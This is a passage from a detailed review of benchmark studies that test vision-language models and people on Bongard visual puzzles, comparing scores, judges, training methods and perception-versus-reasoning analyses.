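Photographs also contain many details unrelated to the rule. BP#3 contrasts outlined shapes with solid ones. In the photographic version, both sides include a red coffee cup on a saucer, and only the colour of the saucer's rim shows which cup counts as an outline. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that the left side showed practical, everyday objects and the right side decorative ones. This can't be the rule, because the cups fit both descriptions.

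People found these puzzles difficult too. Thirty volunteers, mostly master's students, solved 39.2 of the 60 on average, or 65%. Their scores ranged from 23 to 59, and for each of the ten hardest puzzles, fewer than ten volunteers found the solution. Still, all the models together solved about as many puzzles as the lowest-scoring volunteer, and no model solved more than 13 in a single attempt.

The volunteers didn't solve the original drawings, so the study can't show how much harder the photographs made the puzzles for people. This leaves some doubt about the researchers' conclusion, since a model might benefit from familiar images but lose as much or more to the extra detail. The comparison shows that photographs don't make abstract rules easy, but drawings could still cause their own difficulties.

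All eight models scored below 50% on Bongard-RWR, which a solver could get by guessing, since the two query images come from opposite sides. (A model can do worse than guessing if it puts both images on the same side, which is always wrong.) The layout of the images also affected the scores. When the researchers cropped the photographs to squares and closed the gaps between them, the open model Pixtral 12B placed both images correctly in 35 puzzles instead of 26. The rules hadn't changed, so they can't have caused all of the earlier failures.

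### Recognising objects instead of finding the rule

Some photographic puzzles require little more than naming what is in the picture. InternVL2.5 chose the right rule for 99% of the Bongard-HOI puzzles, but the wrong options came from other puzzles and usually mentioned other objects or actions. If the photographs show tennis rackets, a model can choose "swing tennis racket" without comparing the two sides. The 45% score for stating the rule is better evidence, because the model has to work out what the people on the left are doing differently.

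That score may be a little too low, though, because photographs often allow several reasonable answers. In one Bongard-OpenWorld puzzle, the official rule was "underground tunnels beneath the city". GPT-4o answered that the left-hand scenes were mainly indoors or underground and the right-hand ones mainly outdoors. The judges rejected this answer, but the researchers would have accepted it.

The design of Bongard-HOI makes it hard to identify a puzzle's exact rule. Both sides of a puzzle contain the same kind of object, so a solver can't rely on the object alone, but it also never needs to mention the object. The supplement to *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, a 2026 paper by Wüst and colleagues, gives the example of "carry surfboard". Their program-writing method found the rule "holding", which correctly sorted all the labelled photographs. With a different VLM,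 it found "holding or walking".

Wüst and colleagues call these shortcuts. But any rule that separates the two sides counts as a solution, so "holding" is a good answer for those photographs. When the method had 100 labelled photographs, its rules did mention the surfboard. Twelve photographs often aren't enough to single out the rule the designer had in mind, because someone who collects photographs from the web has much less control over irrelevant details than Bongard had over his drawings.

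### Faulty labels

The same supplement describes mistakes in Bongard-OpenWorld. In a puzzle about living rooms with wooden floors, the left-hand images include a dining area and a staircase. In another puzzle, about tomato dishes, one of the right-hand images clearly shows a tomato dish. Mistakes in the query images are worse. One puzzle asks for a gift box with a pink ribbon, but the ribbons in both query images are white, so neither image belongs on the left. In a puzzle about statues of Buddha, the query image that is supposed to match shows Hindu deities.

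Wüst and colleagues call these errors systematic and say they affect multiple puzzles, but they describe only four examples and don't estimate how common the errors are. In the 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each placed both query images correctly in 96 of 100 puzzles. A solver would get about half of the puzzles with arbitrary query labels right by luck, so four failures suggest a rough limit of eight such puzzles, give or take some chance variation. Mistakes in the support images could be more common, because a solver can often still work out the rule from the other images.

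These errors can't explain why the models did better with everyday rules than with abstract ones. Faulty labels would lower the scores on Bongard-OpenWorld, where the models did much better than on Bongard-RWR.

### Coarse and fine concepts

Sixty puzzles are too few to show reliably which kinds of abstract rule are hardest. In *Bongard-RWR+*, Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025) therefore used an image generator to produce 5,400 puzzles. One group is based on BP#52, where the arrows in each left-hand image point in different directions and those in each right-hand image point the same way.

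A VLM described the photographs in Bongard-RWR and wrote 15 variations of each description. The image generator turned these into realistic pictures, and two reviewers discarded about 30% of them. For each of 54 puzzles, the researchers then put together ten left sides and ten right sides and paired each left side with each right side, which gave 100 new puzzles per original. The set covers only 49 concepts, so the extra puzzles make the average for each concept more reliable but don't add new concepts.

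Generated images seem to be a reasonable substitute for photographs. In a comparison with three images per side, average scores on the two kinds of image differed by at most ten percentage points for 40 of the 54 puzzles. The difference was over 20 points for seven puzzles, and the generated version was easier in all seven.

InternVL2.5 chose the right rule from two options 91% of the time and from sixteen options 57% of the time. With sixteen options, it scored close to 75% on rules about shape, size and branching, but below 50% on rules about contours, rotation and angles. Pawlonka and colleagues conclude that VLMs can recognise coarse concepts but have trouble with fine ones, which depend on small visual details or exact spatial relations.

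The model did worse than guessing on some of the fine concepts. Given four options, it chose the right rule 22% of the time for BP#3, which contrasts outlined and solid shapes, and 16% of the time for BP#76, where the difference is whether a shape's long sides curve inwards or outwards. Guessing would give 25%, so the model must have often favoured one of the wrong rules.

The image generator had trouble with some of the same concepts. The reviewers rejected 39% of the images for rules about rotation and 30% for rules about contours, compared with 14% for branching. The remaining images may still have shown these concepts less clearly. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the reviewers also rejected 30% of the images for counting rules, and newer models did well on counting.

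Similar-looking images also made the rule harder to find. InternVL2.5 chose correctly from sixteen options in 50% of the puzzles with the least varied images and 62% of those with the most varied. If a puzzle about vertical objects shows mostly trees, "nature" or "green" may seem just as good an answer. A tree, a building and a standing person have much less in common apart from being vertical.

Sorting new images was harder still. The four open models scored between 48% and 50% on a single query image, and a simple comparison of image features scored 52%. Three newer commercial models did better than the open ones. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, placed 65% of the query images correctly and chose the right rule from sixteen options 82% of the time. It was always right when the rule was one figure against two, and 93% of the time for large against small. Since it averaged only 65%, it must have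 been close to guessing on many other rules.

The closest thing to a human score is the agreement between the two reviewers. They knew the rule and decided whether each generated image fitted the left side, the right side or neither. They gave the same answer for 77% of all the images, counting those they later discarded.

### Satellite images and newer models

Newer models have done much better at stating rules from photographs. *BMRS* (2026) presents 122 puzzles made from satellite and aerial images. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated the rule correctly for 89.3% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 86.9%, while 113 people averaged 74.5%. The best open model scored 42.6%.

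These scores can't be compared directly with those on Bongard-RWR, because the rules are different. Some of the satellite puzzles only require recognising what is in the image, such as boats on one side and aircraft on the other. Others are closer to Bongard's originals, including one that contrasts rectangular shapes with circular ones. People solved 85% of the puzzles about kinds of object but only 53% of those about spatial arrangement. They had the most trouble when the rule depended on where an object was in the image, for example near the top or bottom.

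## Can vision-language models state the rule?

Most of the networks described so far could only sort images, but a VLM can attempt Bongard's original task of stating the rule. Wüst and colleagues tested eight VLMs on Bongard's hundred puzzles and presented the results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. The commercial models were OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The open models were LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5. Only o1 was designed to do long, hidden reasoning before answering.

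### The prompt and the judge

Each model received a single picture showing all twelve images, with a prompt that labeled the six on the left "Set A" and the six on the right "Set B". The model had to describe every image in detail, then work out a rule for each set that didn't apply to any image in the other set. The prompt contained no solved puzzles as examples.

The researchers gave each model every puzzle three times and averaged the results. They list a limit of 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) per answer for every model. If that limit also covered o1's hidden reasoning, it may have cut off some of o1's answers and lowered its score.

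GPT-4o marked each answer against the solution from Foundalis's website, using five examples of marking as a guide. In one example, the solution is "round outlined shapes" against "filled squares", and GPT-4o should accept "white circles" against "black squares". In another, the solution is "circle" against "triangle", and GPT-4o should reject "circle" against "non-circle". That answer would also separate the two sides, so GPT-4o can mark a working rule wrong because it isn't Bongard's.

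Two human experts also marked 696 answers, some from models and some from people, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with them 91% of the time, so about 9% of its verdicts were wrong if the experts were always right. Some of these errors will cancel out, but a difference of two or three puzzles is still very weak evidence that one model is better than another. GPT-4o also marked its own answers, which could have favoured it.

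### The scores

The table gives the number of puzzles solved out of 100, averaged over three runs. In the last two columns, the model chose from a list of rule pairs instead of writing its own.

| Model | Stating the rule | Choosing among 100 pairs | Choosing among 10 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | **43** | **57** | **91** |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 27 | 67 |
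| InternVL2.5 | 16 | 21 | 60 |
| Qwen2-VL | 14 | 11 | 66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 16 | 59 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 6 | 37 |

Even o1 failed on more than half of the puzzles, and some of the failures are surprising. In BP#8, the shapes are on the right in the left-hand images and on the left in the right-hand images. None of the models found this rule in any attempt. Their answers were about distorted shapes, symmetry and curved lines instead.

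The models also differed in which puzzles they solved reliably. On BP#6, which separates triangles from quadrilaterals, GPT-4o was right in all three attempts, o1 in two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one and Gemini 1.5 Pro in none.

### Choosing from a list

As with GPT-4o, lucky guesses explain almost none of o1's rise from 43 to 91. A list could help a model that notices the difference between the two sides but doesn't think of the right way to describe it. This may be partly why o1 solved 14 more puzzles with the full list. But finding the right description can't have been GPT-4o's main difficulty, because GPT-4o did slightly worse with the full list, which included every correct answer.

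The full list also creates a new problem because some of Bongard's rules are very similar. BP#11 contrasts elongated shapes with compact ones. BP#12 makes the same contrast, but for the outline that a rubber band would form if stretched around each shape. o1 solved BP#12 in all three attempts when it had to write its own answer, and twice when it chose from ten pairs. When it chose from a hundred pairs, it never picked the right one, probably because the rule for BP#11 looked just as good.

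Both lists included the correct pair, so having the rule put into words can't explain the further rise from 57 to 91. The shorter list makes it easier to reject the wrong answers. In BP#16, for example, the rule is whether a spiral turns clockwise or counterclockwise. o1 never stated this rule, yet it chose the right pair every time from either list. A model can do this just by recognizing that the images contain spirals, if no other pair on the list mentions them. When the researchers asked about the images one at a time, o1 gave the right direction for only half of them, no better than guessing.

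The score of 91 therefore reflects how often o1 could rule out nine other answers more than how often it understood the rule. Elimination didn't help with every problem. For BP#8, o1 chose the correct pair from ten in only one of three attempts, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

### Twenty people on the same puzzles

Wüst and colleagues also recruited 30 native English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants saw the puzzles in Bongard's order over three sessions of about half an hour each. BP#1 served as an example in the instructions, which left 99 to solve. For each puzzle, participants wrote a rule for each side or clicked "I don't know". They could earn a bonus for correct answers.

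Twenty-three people finished. The researchers excluded two who had attempted too few puzzles and one who had written nonsense in the last session. The other twenty solved 47 of the 99 puzzles on average, and the best participant solved 68. On the same puzzles, o1 averaged 42.

However, these people probably weren't trying their hardest. They skipped puzzles after an average of 49 seconds. In an earlier laboratory study, Depeweg and colleagues didn't let university students skip a puzzle until two minutes had passed. The five students who attempted all of BP#2 to BP#50 solved an average of 42 of the 49 puzzles, and none solved fewer than 40.

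The online participants solved only about 25 of the same 49 puzzles on average. (The paper's text gives an average of 20, but its results for the individual puzzles add up to about 25.) On at least 16 of these puzzles, o1 was right in no more than one of its three attempts, so it reliably solved 33 at most. The comparison is rough because the two studies marked their answers separately, but o1 seems to have been close to the average online participant and well below every student.

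### Where people and models differ

The researchers sorted the 99 puzzles into five groups by their official solutions. Solutions in the "concept" group involve properties such as "triangle" or "convex", and those in the "same" group involve whether certain shapes are alike. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Group | Puzzles | Average person | Top five people | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
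|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 30 | 54 | 69 | **77** | 51 | 50 |
| Size | 6 | 53 | 57 | **67** | 39 | 28 |
| Number | 15 | 36 | **57** | 42 | 24 | 11 |
| Same | 7 | 47 | **74** | 29 | 43 | 29 |
| Spatial | 41 | 46 | **60** | 17 | 14 | 9 |

Overall, o1 solved fewer puzzles than the average person only because of the spatial ones. On the other 58 puzzles, o1 solved 61% and the average person solved 48%. The "size" and "same" groups are too small to say much about, but the difference in the spatial group is large and appears for every model.

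Individual puzzles show the same pattern. Eighteen of the twenty people solved BP#8, but none of the models did. Fifteen people solved BP#75, where the rule is whether the triangle is inside or outside the bend of an arc. The model o1 failed it three times, but Gemini 2.0 Flash found the rule in two of its attempts.

On some problems, o1 did better than people. It solved BP#4, which contrasts convex and nonconvex shapes, in two of three attempts, while none of the twenty people solved it. BP#100, the letter A against the Cyrillic letter Б, was easy for o1, but only six of the English-speaking participants got it right.

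Wüst and colleagues suggest that the models benefit from their wide knowledge, whereas some people may not know geometric concepts like "convex". If so, o1's lead in the concept group may come partly from vocabulary. Someone who doesn't know the technical term can still notice that the shapes on one side have dents, but then has to describe the dents clearly enough to satisfy the judge.

Linhares expected most people to struggle with BP#64, which has ovals, crosses and circles, and only two of the twenty participants solved it. Bongard's careful ordering of the puzzles doesn't seem to have helped these participants much with the "neck" puzzles. Seven solved BP#18, which introduces the neck, and six solved each of the next two. Starting from scratch each time, o1 solved BP#18 in all three attempts and BP#19 in two.

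Wüst and colleagues count 16 puzzles that o1 solved in at least two attempts but no more than half of the participants solved. They report 31 puzzles that more than half of the participants solved but o1 didn't solve at least twice. This doesn't fit their results for the individual puzzles. Only 42 puzzles were solved by more than half of the participants, and o1 solved over half of those, so the 31 should be at most 20.

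People also solved many more of the puzzles. Of the 99, 95 were solved by at least one of the twenty people. The eight models had three attempts each at every puzzle, or 24 in total, but together they solved only 66 of the hundred. Even with more attempts, the same models would probably have left many of the spatial puzzles unsolved.

### A second set of scores, from 2026

Langenfeld and colleagues tested two models on BP#2 to BP#100 for a paper published in February 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44 of the 99 and GPT-4o solved 24. (When they added programs that checked the proposed rules, Claude's score rose to 51.)

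A rule counted as correct only if both human raters accepted it, and they gave no partial credit. The judge used by Wüst and colleagues could accept a partly correct answer if it conveyed the intended rule, so the human marking was stricter. But it was more generous in that the raters could accept any rule that properly separated the two sides, even if it wasn't Bongard's.

These differences affect the scores in opposite directions, so nobody can convert one set of scores into the other. GPT-4o solved 24 of the same 99 puzzles under both systems. This suggests that the marking didn't change the totals much, at least for that model, and that most of the rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 30 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 44 reflects a better model. It's less clear whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet was behind the average person, because the human score of 47 comes from GPT-4o's marking, and either marking system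 could easily shift a score by three puzzles.

Other details of a test can matter as much as the marking. In an earlier version of the study by Wüst and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 21 puzzles, according to The Decoder's news article *vision language models struggle to solve simple visual puzzles*. GPT-4o was ahead of Claude in that version but six puzzles behind it in the 2025 version. In the 2024 tests by Małkiński and colleagues, the best of eight models, which included GPT-4o, solved only 17 of the hundred puzzles from a picture of the whole puzzle.

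### What about current models?

Searches of research papers and the web up to December 2026 found no test of GPT-5, GPT-6, Gemini 3, Gemini 4, or the Claude models of late 2025 and 2026 on all 100 original Bongard problems, though one may exist.

The version of o1 in the 2025 study dates from December 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out two months later. Both models are about two years old, so their scores of 43 and 44 don't establish the limit of what VLMs can do today.

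The closest evidence on a current model is GPT-6-Sol's results on new puzzles that Xu and colleagues generated in October 2026. The table shows the percentage it answered correctly.

| Puzzles | Choosing the rule | Stating the rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that the smaller models had trained on | 69 | 21 | 16 |
| New combinations of rules | 84 | 5 | 5 |

These scores look worse than o1's, but the rules are different and often more complicated, since each new combination has two conditions. GPT-6-Sol seems to have understood the rules when it was given them. It wrote programs to draw examples and counterexamples of a given rule, and about 85% of the scenes were correct.

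The marking is also less reliable at such low scores. The judge, a very small language model called Qwen3.5-2B, agreed with people on 94% of 400 sample answers. That is good enough to compare 20% with 60%, but a 6% error rate could account for most of a score of 5%. The result for Show-o2, one of the small models, appears to confirm this. Before any training on these puzzles, it chose the right new combination only 25% of the time, yet the judge accepted 7% of its stated rules. Show-o2 is unlikely to have found more of the rules than GPT-6-Sol did.

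The first row raises a similar doubt. The judge accepted GPT-6-Sol's rule for 21% of the puzzles, but the model both stated an accepted rule and chose the correct option from the list for only 16%. So in about a quarter of the cases where the judge accepted its rule, it chose the wrong option. Either the model was inconsistent or the judge accepted some wrong rules. Xu and colleagues also limited written explanations to 192 tokens. If this limit applied to GPT-6-Sol and included its hidden reasoning, the test could have seriously understated its ability.

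On the satellite puzzles in *BMRS*, by contrast, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated the rule for almost nine in ten. Scores differ too much between sets of puzzles to estimate how a current model would do on Bongard's hundred. The old weakness in spatial puzzles may have shrunk or disappeared, but only a new test could settle that.

### Training a model on these puzzles

Another way to improve a VLM is to train it on Bongard-style puzzles. In *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on about 105,000 visual puzzles, roughly half of them from Bongard-LOGO, Bongard-HOI and Bongard-RWR+. They called the trained model CogSense-8B.

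In a modified version of the task, the answer is an image. The model receives several images from the left-hand side and has to choose another that belongs with them. The wrong options come from the right-hand side. The model writes out its reasoning before it chooses, but its score depends only on the choice, so it never has to state a correct rule.

The researchers wanted the model to reason in images as well as words. They added a small network that predicts the visual features of the correct option while the model writes. Training reduces the usual text error plus the squared difference between the predicted and real features. In a further stage, the model generates different lines of reasoning, and training favors those that make the right answer more likely and the predicted features more accurate.

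The table gives the percentage of correct choices. "Ordinary training" used the same puzzles without the extra network or the further stage. The realistic images are photographs from Bongard-HOI and computer-generated pictures from Bongard-RWR+.

| Solver | Realistic images | Bongard-LOGO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 34.8 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ordinary training | 76.6 | 63.7 |
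| CogSense-8B | **91.0** | 69.0 |
| o3 | 51.4 | 20.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.9 | 57.5 |
| People | **91.3** | **88.5** |

CogSense-8B nearly matched people on the realistic images and did far better than GPT-5.2, a model OpenAI released in December 2025. But GPT-5.2 and o3 had no training on these puzzles, and most of CogSense-8B's improvement over the original model came from ordinary training. The new method added about 14 points on realistic images and 5 on drawings, which is the difference between the second and third rows.

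The score on realistic images may also overstate how well the model handles new puzzles. Li and colleagues chose the test questions at random and removed them from the training data. But in Bongard-RWR+, each set of left-hand images appears in ten puzzles with different right-hand sides. After a random split, the model would already have seen the left-hand images in most of its test questions grouped together in training. Bongard-HOI supplies more than half of the realistic-image questions and doesn't have this particular problem, so overlap can't explain the whole score. On the drawings, CogSense-8B remained almost 20 points behind people after 12,000 training examples.

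## When a model fails, is it the seeing or the reasoning?

A VLM that states the wrong rule may have misread the drawings, failed to generate the right rule, or generated it but chosen another. To separate these possibilities, Wüst and colleagues gave the same eight models two more tasks with Bongard's hundred puzzles. In the verification task, the models received the rule and had to sort the images. In the hypothesis task, they had to list possible rules without deciding which one was right.

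### Sorting images with the rule provided

A language model first turned the official solution of each puzzle into a question about a single image, such as whether a spiral turns clockwise or counterclockwise. Each VLM then answered the question for all twelve images, one at a time. Most models had three attempts at each image and passed a puzzle if they were right about every image at least twice. The exception, o1, had only one attempt at each image.

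Gemini 2.0 Flash did best but passed only 30 of the 100 puzzles, while GPT-4o and o1 passed 24 each. These totals don't count a lot of partial success, because a single mistake could be enough to fail a puzzle. For example, o1 was right about 77% of the individual images. Its mistakes were concentrated in certain puzzles, and in 18 of them it was right about half of the images or fewer, which is no better than guessing.

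Some failures probably have more to do with the test than with perception. The models were shown each image without the other eleven, and it is hard to judge whether a shape is "large" without something to compare it with. In the open-ended task, o1 stated the rule for BP#2 (large shapes against small ones) in all three attempts, but it sorted only 9 of the 12 images correctly. It sorted only 8 of 12 correctly in BP#1, even though the rule there is whether the image is empty. Every other model got at least 97% of those right, so the wording of the question or a cut-off answer may have caused o1's mistakes.

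The results for spirals in BP#16 are harder to excuse. The direction of a spiral depends on which end you start from, so the prompt specified starting at the centre. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL answered "clockwise" for every image in every attempt, so they got exactly half right. The best model, LLaVA-OneVision, averaged 64%. Starting at the outer end doesn't explain these scores, because a model that did so would get all twelve images wrong.

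Each image in BP#55 has a large shape with a cavity and a small circle near it. The rule is whether the circle is to the left or right of the cavity for someone looking out from inside the shape. If the cavity is at the top, that person's left is also the left of the page, but if it is at the bottom, their left is the right of the page. The models' answers mostly followed the circle's position on the page. GPT-4o, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL all gave the same twelve answers in all three attempts, and six of the twelve were wrong. Guessing would almost never produce this much agreement, so the models were evidently using the wrong feature of the image.

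A right answer doesn't prove that a model saw the image correctly. In BP#29, the rule is whether more small shapes are inside a large figure or outside it. Most of the models' answers were right, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted the shapes correctly. The others could miscount and still be right about which group had more shapes.

### Listing possible rules

In the hypothesis task, each model saw the whole puzzle and listed 20 different pairs of rules. It passed if the right pair was among them. The model o1 passed on 72 puzzles, although it had solved only 44 in at least two of its three open-ended attempts. LLaVA-OneVision had a much larger proportional increase, solving 5 puzzles but listing the right pair for 32.

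This test is lenient, though. Twenty guesses about features like size, number, filling and position will cover many of Bongard's rules even if the model makes little use of the images. Longer lists also give the judge more chances to accept a wrong guess. If it checked each guess separately and accepted 1% of the wrong ones, about 18% of twenty-guess lists with no right answer would still pass.

Some models also solved puzzles whose rule they didn't list. For instance, o1 stated the rule for BP#1 every time but left it out of its list. Each model made only one list per puzzle, so some of these mismatches probably reflect chance variation between answers.

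The most informative puzzle is BP#8 (shapes on the right against shapes on the left), which no model solved. When given the rule, seven of the eight models sorted every image correctly in every attempt, and the other got 94% right, so the models could clearly see where the shapes were. But none included the rule among their 20 suggestions, even though the prompt's example of a rule was about shapes in the bottom and top halves of an image.

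BP#75 shows the opposite problem. Six of the models, including o1, suggested the right rule, whether a triangle is inside or outside the bend of an arc. But when all eight models had to apply it, they scored between 39% and 56%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved the puzzle in two of three attempts, yet it sorted only 39% of the images correctly.

### How the three tasks fit together

The table divides the hundred puzzles by o1's results.

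| Solved the puzzle | Listed the right rule | Sorted all twelve images | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 14 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 26 |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | 4 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| No | Yes | No | 26 |
| No | No | Yes or no | 24 |

o1 passed all three tests on only 14 puzzles, and no other model did so on more than 11. On another 26, o1 solved the puzzle and listed the rule but couldn't sort all the images correctly. Wüst and colleagues suggest that models may infer a likely rule from the puzzle as a whole without applying it to each image. Contamination could produce the same pattern, because a model that has memorized the published answer could state it without analyzing the drawings. BP#18, the first "neck" puzzle, fits either explanation. Although o1 stated the rule in all three attempts, it sorted only six of the twelve images correctly.

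The clearest failures to choose the right rule came in the six puzzles where o1 listed that rule and sorted the images correctly, but gave a different answer when it had to commit to one. In BP#37, for example, a triangle is above a circle on one side and below it on the other. The researchers suggest that a process with several stages might help, such as listing rules and then checking them.

That would be less useful for the 26 puzzles where o1 listed the rule but could neither solve the puzzle nor sort the images. A model that misjudges several images may reject the right rule when checking it against them, so poor perception can look like poor reasoning.

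The layout of the puzzles wasn't the main problem. When the researchers showed each puzzle as twelve separate images instead of one large picture, GPT-4o still solved 24 puzzles, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32, up from 31.

### Recognising shapes without texture

Research on ordinary image recognition also suggests a weakness in perceiving shape. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) tested a CNN called VGG-19 on silhouettes of 40 objects, each filled with the surface texture of a different object. The network's first choice matched the shape for only five of them. It did worst with animals and relied on shape somewhat more for manufactured objects.

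A much larger comparison appeared in *iScience* in September 2026. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 neural networks of many designs, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur, without an outline. Others were filled with many small objects, which kept the objects' inner details but destroyed the overall outline.

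None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. They consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object. Südostschweiz attributes this to the networks' reliance on local details and textures, whereas people prioritize the overall shape.

Difficulty recognising objects by shape matters for Bongard problems because most of the drawings have no informative texture. However, naming a cat from its silhouette is a different task from deciding whether two outlines differ. Nie and colleagues' CNN recognised convex shapes with 97% accuracy after training on line drawings, so a network can learn about shape when it has no other useful cue. The difficulty probably comes from training on photographs, where texture is often enough to identify an object.

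### Describing photographs before reasoning about them

A more direct way to separate seeing from reasoning is to let one model describe the images and another find the rule. Vaishnav and Tammet (2025), in *A Cognitive Paradigm Approach to Probe the Perception-Reasoning Interface in VLMs*, tried this with 500 photographic puzzles from Bongard-OpenWorld, in the classification form. They compared three procedures:

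| Procedure | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| See all thirteen images at once and classify the query | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| State a rule from the twelve support images, then apply it to the query | 88.0% | 86.8% |
| Describe each image separately, then use only the descriptions | 92.8% | 93.6% |

Both models did best when they described each photograph first and then reasoned from their own descriptions. They could therefore see most of what mattered and reason about it, but they did less well when they had to do both in one step. Neither "seeing" nor "reasoning" describes this third kind of failure very well.

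Linhares argued that a description of one image, written without reference to the rest of the puzzle, may leave out what matters. This seems to be less of a problem with everyday photographs, because a detailed description will usually mention the activity or object in the rule.

Several open models did much worse with their own descriptions. The researchers then had the same models reason from GPT-4o's descriptions instead.

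| Model | Using its own descriptions | Using GPT-4o's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 66.2% | 80.6% |
| Llama-Vision 11B | 53.4% | 84.2% |
| Llama-Vision 90B | 55.1% | 91.0% |

Phi-4, a Microsoft language model that can't process images, scored 92.0% with GPT-4o's descriptions. People average 91% on this set. Because the reasoning model stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the open models' main difficulty was producing the descriptions. It doesn't show whether they missed details in the images or detected them and left them out.

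In another test, the models received a rule written by GPT-4o and had to apply it to the query image. Llama-Vision 11B accepted 98.4% of the images that fitted the rule, but rejected only 38.0% of those that didn't. A model that tends to answer "yes" can therefore look better at recognising a concept than it is.

The approach failed on Bongard-LOGO, where GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 both scored about 50%. Vaishnav and Tammet suggest this may be because the models had too little training on abstract shapes, or because ordinary descriptions don't capture the geometry precisely enough.

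### Replacing the drawings with programs

Every drawing in Bongard-LOGO comes with the exact action program that produced it, which avoids the problem of imprecise descriptions. In *Symbolic Grounding Reveals Representational Bottlenecks in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Vaishnav and Tammet (2026) gave twelve language models these programs instead of the pictures. For each question, the models received the programs for the twelve support images and one query, then had to state a rule and classify the query. The test had 2,000 questions, 500 from each of the four test sets.

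For comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received the pictures. In the table, "abstract" is the average of the new-combination and held-out-attribute sets, which the paper calls "human-designed".

| What the models received | Free-form | Basic | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures (Gemini 2.5 Flash only) | 50.2% | 49.8% | 50.1% |
| Action programs | 78.1% | 68.8% | 61.0% |
| The same commands as steps in English | 79.3% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
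| Action programs and the rule | 79.3% | 70.0% | 61.1% |

The best model on the free-form puzzles, Phi-4-Reasoning, scored 96.2% with the action programs. Vaishnav and Tammet conclude that the main bottleneck is representation. On this view, language models can reason well about these puzzles, but VLMs don't extract the precise geometry from the pictures.

The main comparison can't establish this, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is not one of the twelve models that received programs, and the difference in scores could be partly due to the models. Gemini's result is also unusually low. Raghuraman and colleagues reported 65.0% for GPT-4o with the Bongard-LOGO pictures. Averaged over the four test sets in the same way, the twelve language models scored 67.2% with the programs, only about two points more. This comparison is also rough, because the prompts differed, but it suggests that the advantage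 of programs over pictures may be much smaller than it appears in the table.

The paper also compares conditions within a group of four VLMs. On free-form puzzles, they averaged 62.6% in what the paper calls a visual baseline, and 62.4% when they received all the programs plus a picture of the query. But the paper describes the baseline inconsistently. Its appendix calls it "purely visual", but also states that in every condition the support images were given as programs and only the query came with a picture.

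The second description is more likely to be correct, since one of the four models is LLaVA-Llama3, which Vaishnav and Tammet left out of their 2025 test with thirteen images because of its input limits. If the second description is correct, the study never compares pictures with programs in the same model. If the baseline was purely visual, the four models did just as well with pictures as with programs, which would contradict the paper's conclusion.

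Adding a picture may even have hurt performance. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, scored 83.2% on free-form puzzles with the programs alone and 70.4% when it also received a picture of the query. The prompts also differed, so the picture may not be the only cause.

### Comparing text instead of shapes

Another problem with the free-form scores is that a solver can compare the query's text with the text of the left-hand examples, without working out what any of the shapes look like. This is possible because the concept in a free-form puzzle is itself an action program, so all six left-hand images should have the same commands, whatever their size and angle.

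The mistakes fit this explanation. The models accepted 98.5% of the free-form queries that matched the concept but rejected only 61.4% of those that didn't. A matching program is easy to recognise as a copy, whereas a program from the other side may differ in only one command, which is easy to overlook.

Vaishnav and Tammet ran two tests to check whether the models were using superficial clues. In the first, they randomly shuffled the twelve support programs between the two sides and left the query and its correct answer unchanged. Accuracy on free-form puzzles fell only from 78.1% to 70.6%, and Phi-4-Reasoning still scored 86.8%. According to the researchers, the shuffled sides can still suggest other rules that partly agree with the query's original answer. They therefore treat the fall in accuracy, rather than the remaining score, as the important result.

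That explanation is incomplete. Every random shuffle is as likely as the same shuffle with the two sides exchanged. A solver that treats both sides alike would give opposite answers to these two versions, so it would be right half the time on average. The models scored 70.6%, so they must have used something that the shuffling did not remove.

After the support programs are shuffled between the two sides, a solver can still usually get the right answer by checking whether the query's text appears among the positive examples, even though the examples on each side no longer share a rule. A query that fits the concept has the same commands as six of the support programs, and the chance that the shuffle moves all six to the negative side is 1 in 924. A query that doesn't fit the concept will often match none of the positive examples.

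In the second test, the researchers shuffled the commands within the query's program. Free-form accuracy fell to 58.0%, and Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 52.6%. This shows that the models weren't just counting which commands appeared, but not whether they were comparing text or understanding shapes. Shuffling breaks the text's match with the other programs and usually changes the shape too, so either kind of solver would start to reject queries that the test still counts as positive.

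The result on basic puzzles supports the paper's conclusion less well. Shuffling the commands usually changes those shapes too, though it leaves a square unchanged, but accuracy fell only from 68.8% to 64.2%. If the models had worked out the shapes from the programs, they should have rejected many more of the altered queries. They were probably relying at least partly on which commands the programs contained.

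### Exact descriptions and abstract rules

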